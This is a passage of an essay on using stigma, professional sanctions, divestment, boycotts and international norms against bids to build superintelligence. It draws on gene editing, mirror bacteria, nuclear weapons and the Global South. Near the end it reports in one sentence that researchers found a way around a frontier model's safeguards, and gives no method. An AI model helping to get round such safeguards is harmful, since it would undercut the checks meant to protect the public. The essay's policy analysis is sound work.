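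These companies don't claim a right to make gene-edited babies now. Preventive promises to establish safety first. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Tie hopes her data will persuade Congress to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration considering trials of embryo editing. Stigma still affects the business. One investor told the *Financial Times* that ethical concerns were keeping his firm out, and Tie attracts extra suspicion because she had a personal relationship with He Jiankui after his release from prison. She says he has no part in Origin.

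Scientific societies have both relaxed and tightened their positions on heritable editing. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research reclassified it from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". In 2025 two gene-therapy societies and an industry group called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members treat patients without altering future generations, and they have a selfish reason to police heritable editing because a scandal over designer babies could damage their work. Academics still mostly respect the limit. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that the Columbia team that edited embryos more precisely in June 2026 described clinical use as "premature".

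The prohibition on births from edited embryos has therefore survived better than the stigma on wanting them. Neither *Nature* nor *JAMA* published He Jiankui's paper. TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* reports that, in the journal *Trends in Genetics*, Tie has now called embryo editing a "moral imperative" and argued for public funding. Publishing an argument is different from publishing an illegal experiment, but a norm that forbids an act only until it is safe gives people a respectable reason to work towards it. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would likewise lift its prohibition once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, so an AI company could describe nearly everything it does as preparation for meeting those conditions.

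### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists took a firmer position in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror life". Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left- and right-handed, and living things use only one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, are made from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to detect it, because they recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it. If it escaped, it might spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

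The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to make one and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. Kate Adamala, one of them, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up after studying the risks.

Mirror bacteria are a closer parallel to superintelligence than gene-edited babies are. The feared harm comes from making them at all, it could be global and irreversible, and the warning rests on a forecast, not a past accident. The warning also shows that researchers can renounce a goal that some of them found exciting, though they had little else to lose. No large company was selling mirror bacteria, and the warning exempted individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Researchers still disagree about where to stop. Some would allow a mirror ribosome, the machinery that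 builds proteins, while others think it would bring researchers too close to making a whole mirror cell. Nobody is known to have defied the warning, so it has not yet been tested as He Jiankui tested the norm against edited babies.

### The same instruments in AI

If a talented researcher joins a bid for superintelligence and most of her profession disapproves, nobody can take away her licence, because she doesn't need one. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it. A government could license companies or large training runs, but that would give her colleagues no power over her personally.

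She would not lose her job either, since her employer would be making the bid. He Jiankui's punishments depended on one another. His university disowned him, which gave *Nature* a reason to drop his paper. An AI company would instead defend its researcher and probably promote her. Universities could still refuse to give her a joint appointment or an honorary degree, and professional societies could withhold prizes. Those penalties are small compared with her salary, but they might matter to her if she cares about her standing as a scientist.

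Conference organizers could reject papers on ethical grounds from a researcher who joins a bid for superintelligence. That would trouble a doctoral student more than a company that already wants to keep its methods secret. OpenAI withheld the size, design and training data of GPT-4 in 2023, and customers still used it. A boycott would harm company researchers who still publish the most, including safety researchers, and outsiders would learn less about the companies' work.

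Grants offer even less leverage. Public funders can influence academics, but Preventive raised its money from private investors. OpenAI raised more than a thousand times as much in a single funding round in 2025. Pressuring investors and employers is a separate tactic that doesn't depend on the profession.

Prosecutors could charge her if legislators passed something like the Sanders and Casar bill. Without such a law, prosecutors have no obvious equivalent of the medical law under which He Jiankui was convicted, because training a powerful model doesn't require permission the way treating a patient does.

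AI also lacks a strong neighbouring group with an interest in disowning the offender. Gene therapists can condemn embryo editing without giving up any of their own work. The nearest equivalent might be people who build specialized AI for medicine or engineering. They would suffer if a disaster at a leading company brought strict rules for everyone, and they could argue that superintelligence isn't part of their field. But so far the leading companies set the standard of success in AI, and many researchers elsewhere would like to work for them.

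### Shaming individuals

Some writers who fear human extinction want to shame the people who build advanced AI, which can be done without licences, journals or courts. They argue that people naturally direct moral judgement at other people, not at abstractions such as "race dynamics", and that the public won't believe campaigners who say an industry may kill everyone's children but stay friendly with its staff. They also think that laws depend on stigma, because police will not enforce a ban against rich and determined companies unless they believe the ban is right. They would denounce and ostracize AI researchers, then welcome back those who quit and revealed what they had seen.

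Other people who share their fears object that calling someone evil ends the conversation in which he might change his mind. They would rather condemn the work than the person doing it. The criminologist John Braithwaite made a similar distinction in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), arguing that shame reduces offending when a community condemns the act but still accepts the person, and that treating him as an outcast drives him towards others who approve of what he did. An AI researcher can easily find such people, since his colleagues, investors and many of his friends may already admire him. One OpenAI safety researcher responded to comparisons with Nazis by saying that he didn't want to talk to the people who made them.

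Another objection is that severe condemnation may work when most people already agree, but a small group that tries it too early forces onlookers to take sides, and they may well side with the accused. Supporters of shaming reply that most of the public already worries about AI and simply doesn't realize how many others do. The He Jiankui affair supports the objection. The condemnation was effective partly because it was nearly unanimous, and his critics were the leading experts in his field, whereas some of the leading experts in AI run the companies.

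That is one reason some critics would direct shame at chief executives. Executives choose the goal, defend it in public and have less claim to sympathy than a junior engineer. Constance Lytton, a British suffragette, wrote warmly of many of the policemen and prison guards she met and kept her anger for those in charge. But executives also have the most wealth and admiration to offset the shame. Companies may be more vulnerable to pressure on their researchers, because only a few thousand people have the skills and a company cannot easily replace many of them at once.

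Who gets punished also affects who will report a secret project. Dozens of people could have exposed He Jiankui's experiment before the births, and none of them did. If a company secretly began a bid for superintelligence, its staff would probably be the first to know. Some of them would have helped with the work, and they would be more likely to come forward if they expected to be forgiven rather than treated as criminals.

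## Stigma aimed at companies

An AI company can shield its researchers from most of the punishments that ended He Jiankui's career, but the company itself needs investors, customers, recruits, suppliers and insurers, as well as politicians willing to let it operate. Any of them could refuse to deal with it because they found its bid for superintelligence disgraceful.

The nuclear taboo is a poor guide to stigma aimed at companies because it binds governments, which can use taxes to pay for weapons that taxpayers dislike. Campaigns against companies that sell weapons, cigarettes and fossil fuels are a better guide.

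### Cluster bombs and nuclear weapons

In August 2016 the American manufacturer Textron announced that it would stop making cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area and often leave unexploded ones behind. More than a hundred states had signed a treaty against them, though the United States had not. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had excluded Textron in 2009, and other investors had similar policies. But Textron also had few orders, and it said that foreign sales needed approval, which the American government had become reluctant to give. That spring the Obama administration had reportedly suspended cluster-bomb transfers to Saudi Arabia, which was using them in Yemen.

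Investors were therefore only part of the reason Textron stopped making cluster bombs, and probably a smaller part than politicians. Textron could also give them up easily because it mostly sold other things, including Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters. Alphabet could likewise abandon a bid for superintelligence and keep its search engine, but OpenAI and Anthropic have much less other business to rely on. Textron's exit also did not change the policy of its main customer, the United States, which kept its old stocks and sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023.

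The Norwegian fund, which invests the country's oil and gas income, has excluded companies on a larger scale than most investors. Between 2015 and 2025 it excluded 88 on the advice of its Council on Ethics, according to the council's report *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, and readmitted 20 whose offending activities had stopped. Excluding a company for its conduct takes a lot of judgement, while excluding one for its products, such as nuclear weapons or tobacco, is almost automatic. The council still had trouble with nuclear weapons, because each one has hundreds of specially made parts and it could not exclude every supplier. A rule against suppliers to a bid for superintelligence would be harder to write, because the same chips also run ordinary chatbots.

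PAX, a Dutch peace organization, and ICAN have tracked the financing of nuclear-weapon producers for years in the series "Don't Bank on the Bomb". Muñoz's *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*, which covers the previous edition, reports that the number of institutions with significant links to these companies had fallen by a quarter since the treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in 2021. Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction* summarizes another report in the series, which examined the exclusion policies of 109 institutions.

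The decline has since reversed. PAX and ICAN's *Investing in the Arms Race*, published in April 2026, counts 301 institutions, up from 260. They held more than $709 billion in the producers' shares and bonds, an increase of over $195 billion. Higher share prices probably account for some of the increase, but PAX and ICAN describe growing pressure on investors to finance defence, and some institutions have announced policy changes.

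Norway may change its policy too. ICAN (2026) told a government commission in September that it and its partners had worked with investors since 2013 to push companies out of the nuclear weapons business. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (News in English, 2026) reports that the commission nevertheless proposed in October letting the fund invest in some companies tied to nuclear weapons, which infuriated its critics. Investors' disapproval seems to weaken when they feel threatened, which is also when governments are most likely to want superintelligence.

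### Cigarettes and coal

Tobacco companies have survived decades of stigma. The Norwegian fund has excluded them since 2010, and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, stopped buying their shares in 2000. A consultant estimated that this decision had cost CalPERS about $3 billion in returns by 2014, because tobacco remained profitable.

Smoking, by contrast, fell from about 42 percent of American adults in 1965 to little more than a tenth now. Governments taxed cigarettes, restricted advertising and banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants, partly because non-smokers learned that other people's smoke could harm them. So a stigma can reduce demand even for an addictive product that people use every day. But the decline took half a century, and smokers also had a strong reason to quit for their own health.

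Coal companies are more vulnerable to their lenders. By the end of 2025, the Norwegian fund had excluded 65 companies under a separate rule on coal, but the better evidence concerns banks. The economists Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that coal companies borrowed less and were more likely to close plants when their banks adopted policies against lending to the industry. Refusing a loan withholds new money from a company, which selling its existing shares to another investor does not do.

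### What divestment does to the cost of capital

In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) consider two ways selling shares could still affect a company. The new owners might make it behave better, but that is unlikely when the previous owners sold because they cared more about its behavior. Alternatively, the share price might fall far enough to raise the company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors. Some of its projects would then no longer be worth doing.

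They estimate the second effect with a formula:

Δ ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

- Δ is the extra cost of capital for the shunned companies.
- MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares compared with safe assets.
- V is the shunned companies' share of the stock market.
- γ is the share of investors' wealth whose owners refuse to hold those companies.
- ρ is the correlation between the returns on shunned shares and on other shares.

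The term γ/(1 − γ) grows quickly as more investors abstain, because the remaining investors have to hold all the shunned shares. The last term is small when the two groups of shares rise and fall together, because investors will then hold one instead of the other for a tiny discount.

For the inputs, Berk and van Binsbergen take a risk premium of 6 percent. They count a company as shunned if FTSE, which compiles stock-market indexes, leaves it out of its ethical index of American shares. Those companies made up 27 percent of the market, and their correlation with the rest was 0.93. Ethical funds held about 2 percent of mutual-fund assets. This gives

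6% × 27% × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%,

or about 0.45 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), which they report as 0.44. A company that previously had to offer investors 8 percent would now have to offer 8.0045 percent. The highest estimates of γ are around 33 percent, and even that raises the result only to about 11 basis points. They also checked what happened when companies joined the ethical index, and found an average price rise of 0.24 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

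Some researchers think the effect is larger. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that shares in tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies earned higher returns than comparable shares, as they would if investors demanded a discount to hold them. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi replied in 2017 that other features of these companies, such as high profitability, explain the difference.

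### How much capital would have to abstain

The same formula gives a rough answer for AI. Suppose that the companies making or financing bids for superintelligence account for a quarter of the stock market, and that their correlation with other shares is 0.8, a lower figure that Berk and van Binsbergen tried for a different group of companies. Both numbers are illustrative.

| Share of capital that abstains | Extra cost with the original inputs | Extra cost for AI companies |
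|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 basis points | 1 basis point |
| 10% | 2 | 6 |
| 33% | 11 | 27 |
| 50% | 22 | 54 |
| 65% | 41 | 100 |
| 82% | 100 | 246 |

Investors holding about two-thirds of all capital would have to refuse to invest in AI companies to raise those companies' cost of capital by one percentage point. With the original inputs, the share is 82 percent, which fits Berk and van Binsbergen's conclusion that a significant effect requires more than 80 percent. The lower rows are only approximate, but they describe behaviour so far from today's that the imprecision hardly matters.

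The same effect is harder to produce against a single company. If the company made up 2 percent of the market and its shares had a correlation of 0.5 with other shares, investors holding around 92 percent of capital would have to avoid its shares, because the remaining investors could easily absorb such a small holding.

One percentage point might not stop a bid for superintelligence anyway. It could matter to a company that borrows to build data centres, but an investor who hopes superintelligence will multiply his money many times over will barely notice it.

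OpenAI and Anthropic also raise much of their money in private funding rounds, where investors who refuse withhold new capital. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*). SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, committed about that much to OpenAI by itself in 2025, so campaigners would have to deter nearly every large investor. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. Once a company is in the main stock-market indexes, funds that track them buy its shares automatically, so avoiding the shares takes a deliberate decision.

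OpenAI and Anthropic now also have large revenues. Citing unnamed sources, Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion a year in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). In August, Reuters cited a source saying Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are unaudited and scale recent months up to a full year, and both companies still spend enormous sums. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can pay for much of their AI work with profits from older businesses, so they depend less on new investors.

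The size of the big technology companies also protects them from exclusion by investors. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the exclusion of companies from its sovereign wealth fund. According to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*, legislators feared that the ethics council would recommend excluding Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft for providing services to the Israeli government. The three made up $103 billion of the fund's $1.9 trillion. IPE, a pensions publication, quotes the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, as saying that a fund unable to own the world's largest companies "can hardly remain a global index fund".

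One of the world's most scrupulous large funds changed its rules when they threatened its biggest technology holdings. The change had nothing to do with superintelligence, but it is the most relevant evidence on whether investors would exclude AI companies. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) states that the fund can still question companies, vote its shares and sell them within its ordinary investment mandate.

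### The political case for divestment

Campaigners can accept this arithmetic and still favour divestment if their main aim is to change what politicians and the public find acceptable. Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury make this argument in *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (2013). They expected divestment to have little direct financial effect on fossil-fuel companies and thought stigma was the greater threat. Almost all the earlier campaigns they reviewed, including those over tobacco and apartheid, had helped bring about restrictive laws.

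The boycott of South Africa under apartheid is the usual example of stigma aimed at companies. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan found in 1999 that it had little visible effect on the share prices of American companies that did business there. But after years of divestment by universities, churches and cities, Congress imposed sanctions in 1986 over President Reagan's veto.

It is hard to tell how much divestment contributed to the sanctions, because opposition to apartheid drove both. The political argument for divestment is still better than the financial one, since a university with a tiny share of the world's capital may have a large share of its prestige. By that argument, a campaign against a bid for superintelligence would count as successful if a few respected institutions publicly explained why they refused to invest, even if other investors immediately bought the shares.

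AI companies can compete for politicians' approval too, and they have more money to spend on it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million each to a group that supports President Trump and a group that campaigns for AI deregulation, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

### Boycotts, shareholders and staff

The largest boycott of an AI company so far is QuitGPT, which asks people to stop using ChatGPT. It grew quickly at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on a classified US Department of Defense network after Anthropic had refused a similar arrangement. The organizers claimed more than 1.5 million participants, according to Farrant (2026) in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* later reported 2.5 million, but that figure included people who had only shared news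 of the boycott on social media. The campaign counted 700,000 people who had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR.

The stigma briefly affected people's behaviour. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) cites estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower that on 28 February Americans removed the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the previous day's rate. Downloads of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose by 51 percent the same day.

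The financial damage was probably small. If the 700,000 people who pledged to cancel had been paying $20 a month and had all cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, about a quarter of one percent of its reported revenue. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users during the boycott and has since passed a billion, according to TVN24's *Już nie moda, a trend. Ponad miliard tygodniowo*, a Polish report from September. Google's Gemini app has about a billion users a month.

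QuitGPT's supporters objected to military work and political donations, and many seem to have switched to another frontier AI company. A boycott over superintelligence would have to cover Anthropic, Google and several others at once, leaving people with no comparable product to switch to.

Some customers are pressing AI companies not to coordinate a slowdown. In September 2026, paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them under antitrust law, according to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of an Associated Press report. They claim that the companies have agreed to slow AI development and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that a pause may be necessary for safety but object to companies arranging one among themselves.

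Shareholders have mostly asked for information. In February 2024, 37.5 percent of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. That is high support for a proposal management opposed, but a report would not stop a bid for superintelligence. A majority would be almost impossible to win at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, or at Alphabet, where the two founders do. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors buy shares and vote them instead of selling, but that advice suits companies with ordinary voting rules. No large fund appears to have excluded a company for pursuing superintelligence.

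There is no full count of people who have left AI companies on moral grounds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in 2024, told *Fortune* that about half of the roughly thirty people working there on the safety of very advanced AI had left. Some had joined Anthropic, including Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence. Coxon's resignation in 2026 received far more attention, but it was one departure from a company that many people want to join.

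In late 2025 several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. They were acting out of fear of enormous losses from many claims at once, not moral disapproval. Even so, a company that cannot insure an activity may find it harder to convince others that the activity is responsible.

### Geoffrey Miller's backlash

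The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that a moral backlash could delay AGI for decades, perhaps more effectively than regulation. He expected it to begin with visible harms, such as unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violence committed with its help. Films and novels have already taught people to fear intelligent machines, so campaigners would only have to connect those fears to real companies.

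In his account, the stigma then spreads by association. Talented people leave AI because their friends and families think the work is evil, and because they can earn a good living in other kinds of computing. Investors avoid AI companies, and then larger companies that own a stake in them. Banks, landlords and suppliers of computing equipment withdraw to protect their reputations. Politicians find it easier to pass laws against work that the public already condemns, and neighbours and colleagues help enforce those laws.

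Events since then support the first part of his forecast better than the second. The public has become worried about AI but has not shunned the companies that make it. Tom's Guide's *Would you give up ChatGPT to stop AI data centers?* (2026) cites an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has grown quickly. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian summary of a *Guardian* report, says that 681 people volunteered in the week when Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone. Pull the Plug, a British group that disrupts industry events, has about 300 members. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have gained customers and investors throughout this period.

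Pornography is a difficult counterexample for Miller because it is a huge business despite the disapproval attached to it. He replies that a few people with cheap equipment can make pornography, whereas advanced AI requires vast amounts of money, rare skills and specialized hardware, so stigma could damage it in more places. This reply is convincing about suppliers and researchers but less so about funding, because the expected profits that drive up spending on AI also attract people willing to put up with disapproval.

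A more serious objection is that AI companies sell something useful. Most people have never bought anything from a maker of nuclear warheads, so they lose nothing by despising it. A student or an office worker might have to give up a tool she uses every day to shun OpenAI, and she may feel like a hypocrite if she condemns the company while paying for its product. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs a data company, said at a CNBC event that people who call themselves "anti-AI" are "using it", according to Tom's Guide. But some regular users replied on Reddit that they would gladly see the technology abolished. A person can use AI because her colleagues do and still vote to restrict it, just as many drivers support limits on cars.

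Selling to the public also makes a company easier to hurt. A warhead maker with a government contract can ignore consumers, but an AI company has a brand to protect and customers who can easily switch to a rival. Campaigners could use this by opposing a company's bid for superintelligence but not its existing chatbot. Customers would then only have to ask the company to stop something that doesn't currently benefit them.

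### Less scrupulous replacements

If stigma drives one company out, another may take over the work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, but the programme continued with other contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon after a similar refusal by Anthropic.

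The people who remain may also care less about safety. A conscientious researcher who resigns leaves her job to someone with fewer doubts, just as a conscientious shareholder sells to someone less concerned. A company that has more trouble raising money might cut safety research before work that brings in revenue. Stigma could therefore reduce the number of bids but make each one more dangerous.

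The effect of a company's withdrawal depends on whether replacements can catch up. Google was one of many companies that could analyse drone footage, whereas only a few can train the most capable AI models. If campaigners stigmatized all of those few equally, the others would gain less from any one company's withdrawal. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would be even harder to replace, so stigmatizing them could slow every bid at once, though they and their investors have strong reasons to resist.

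A government could also fund a bid itself. It would not need customers, and it could recruit companies that had lost their private investors.

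## Unequal rules and the Global South

A government that paid for its own bid would not have to worry about customers or investors, but it might care what other governments thought. Most governments have no prospect of building superintelligence, including nearly all those in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These governments are more likely to condemn a bid if they think the rule against it is fair.

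Governments that object to a rule may be complaining of hierarchy, meaning the rule gives some states rights it denies to others, or of hypocrisy, meaning those who preach the rule break it. The NPT lets China have nuclear weapons but forbids Brazil from having them, so Brazil can complain of hierarchy even if China keeps all its promises. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds all its members equally, so when Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, the charge was hypocrisy. A state can answer a charge of hypocrisy by obeying the rule, but the hierarchy remains until the rule is changed.

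### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were operating. According to Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), the authority would have made decisions by majority vote, outside the Security Council, and the United States could count on a majority.

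The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order of Baruch's plan. A telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, quotes Gromyko's proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy "existing stores" of them. Both plans would have ended with no country owning a bomb, so the inequality between countries was in the timing. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to inspectors while the United States still had a monopoly.

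The Soviet alternative also had a serious fault. In a General Assembly debate recorded by the United Nations, a delegate objected that it had no "effective means" of enforcement. The United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether anyone else was building them. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *1946*. The vote was of little use without Soviet support, because the Soviet Union was the country most likely to build the next bomb.

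A fairer plan might have failed too. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin's bomb project was already under way. His government was right to complain that the plan created a hierarchy, but the complaint was also a convenient reason to reject it.

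### "Nuclear apartheid"

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He complained that the NPT "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots", and that most countries outside Africa and southern Asia either had the bomb or were protected by a state that did. He asked why deterrence would not work in India if it worked in the West. The treaty's members had extended it indefinitely in 1995, which he thought made the inequality permanent.

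Singh also accused the nuclear powers of hypocrisy. They had carried out more than 2,000 tests before they opened a treaty to ban testing. He said China had broken the NPT by helping Pakistan with nuclear weapons. India, by contrast, had called for an end to testing in 1954 and proposed a phased plan to abolish nuclear weapons in 1988.

He demanded universal disarmament or "equal security for the entire world". Either would have ended the hierarchy, and India chose the second, which added another nuclear power. Objecting to hierarchy can therefore lead a state away from restraint as easily as towards it.

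Fairness may not have been India's main motive either. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus that India needed the bomb for security and to the public's strong desire for international recognition. A critic in Himal Southasian pointed out that India had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent", so the tests also exposed it to a charge of hypocrisy.

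### Disarmament and the prohibition treaty

In 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states had to conclude the disarmament negotiations promised in the NPT. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But none of the five recognized nuclear states has given up its arsenal, and China is enlarging its own. Many members had accepted the treaty's hierarchy as temporary, and they came to resent it because the nuclear states had not kept their promise.

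States without nuclear weapons responded to these unequal rules with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the push for negotiations, which were held in 2017 under rules that gave no country a veto. The treaty forbids every member to develop, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and it commits members to helping the victims of past use and testing. It took effect in 2021, and more than seventy states have joined.

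The treaty applies the same rules to every state, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. India stayed away from the talks, although Singh had promised in 1998 that it would be at the forefront of calls for a convention against nuclear weapons. Indian diplomats said they wanted a treaty with verification, negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block a decision. Whatever the merits of that argument, India had less to gain from equal rules once it was one of the nuclear-armed states it had complained about. A ban on superintelligence could end up in the same position, supported by well over a hundred governments but without the two that matter most.

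### How weak states helped build the taboo

The history of the taboo on use is more encouraging. Tannenwald rejects the usual view that powerful states make security norms for their own benefit. The United States opposed a ban on using nuclear weapons, but protesters and governments without the bomb, which she calls a "coalition of the weak", promoted one.

Some of these governments were reacting to events in their own region. Ghana froze French assets when France tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960. In November 1961, African and Asian states persuaded the General Assembly to declare the use of nuclear weapons a crime against mankind, by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against. The non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, kept proposing similar resolutions, and Tannenwald finds that American officials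 repeatedly felt they had to "show progress" on arms control in response.

The United States made some concessions. It accepted its first legal limit on using nuclear weapons when it agreed to respect a nuclear-free zone in Latin America, which Mexico had championed. In 1978 it promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT, although it kept exceptions and never ruled out first use in general. Many of the weak states also had Soviet support, and both superpowers had their own reasons to fear escalation. So the weak states probably hastened and widened the taboo, but they probably could not have established it alone.

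India's position again shows the difference between rules on possession and rules on use. In 1999, a year after its nuclear tests, India announced that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and it criticized the major powers for refusing to make the same pledge. In 2003 it made an exception for chemical and biological attacks. A rule against first use protected a weaker state and applied to everyone, but the rule against acquisition required India to give up something that China could keep.

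### What governments have asked for

Governments outside the leading powers have mostly asked for more AI. In February 2026 they met in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series that began in Britain with a focus on safety. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) concerns skills, energy, science and affordable access to "AI resources". It contains the word "voluntary" ten times and does not mention superintelligence or limits on what anyone may build. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and organizations endorsing it, including the United States and China. The ministry's list has since grown to 92 and includes twelve African states, but not Nigeria or South Africa.

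Other official texts have similar priorities:

- At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, and that the Global South lacked computing power, talent and data.
- African governments meeting in Kigali that April proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, including computing infrastructure.
- Brazil hosted the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025. Their statement on AI asked for the United Nations to lead its governance and for developing countries to get better access to the technology.
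- The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. Both dealt largely with development and the gap between rich and poor countries, and both left out military AI.

The General Assembly also created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members summarize research on civilian AI but do not recommend policy. When the Assembly voted on the members in February 2026, 117 states approved them and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel may matter for a norm against bids because most warnings about superintelligence have come from scientists and companies in a few rich countries. A government such as Kenya's or Brazil's might more readily trust a panel it had helped to appoint.

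A government can hold these positions without opposing a ban on superintelligence, because it can want AI and still fear one form of it. Tannenwald notes that many non-nuclear states opposed nuclear weapons while remaining interested in nuclear power. But the governments in New Delhi had heard the case for a ban and did not take it up. That week Philip Hunt, a British peer, had urged them in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to heed calls for a prohibition. He wanted Britain to lead the effort, citing its role in negotiating the NPT. That may be a poor recommendation to states that consider the NPT unfair, since Britain is one of the five countries the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. A sponsor with no nuclear weapons and no leading AI company would be harder to accuse of protecting its own position, as Mexico was in the 1960s.

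### China's stated position

China officially calls for human control of AI and objects to a hierarchy among countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control and that all countries have an equal right to develop it. It also opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct other countries. The following month, at Bletchley Park in Britain, China joined the United States and others in recognizing that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

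None of these statements is a promise not to build superintelligence, but they are compatible with one, since a government that insists on human control could hardly object in principle to a rule against uncontrollable AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. If they are right, China might give up relatively little by accepting such a rule.

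But the Soviet Union also condemned the American nuclear monopoly while building its own bomb. The best test of China's sincerity would be a proposal to put both countries under the same limits and inspectors on the same day. The United States hasn't yet made such a proposal. If China rejected one, it couldn't be because the rules were unequal.

### Chips and passports

The United States has offered other countries a set of export controls. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips fairly freely, about two dozen adversaries could not, and everyone else, including India and Brazil but also Switzerland and Poland, faced limits. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before the limits took effect, and in December it said that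 Nvidia could sell a powerful chip to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. This arrangement made it harder to present the controls as a response to danger.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order made no exception for citizens of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

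The government was apparently worried about hacking. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not easily judge the dispute because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out.

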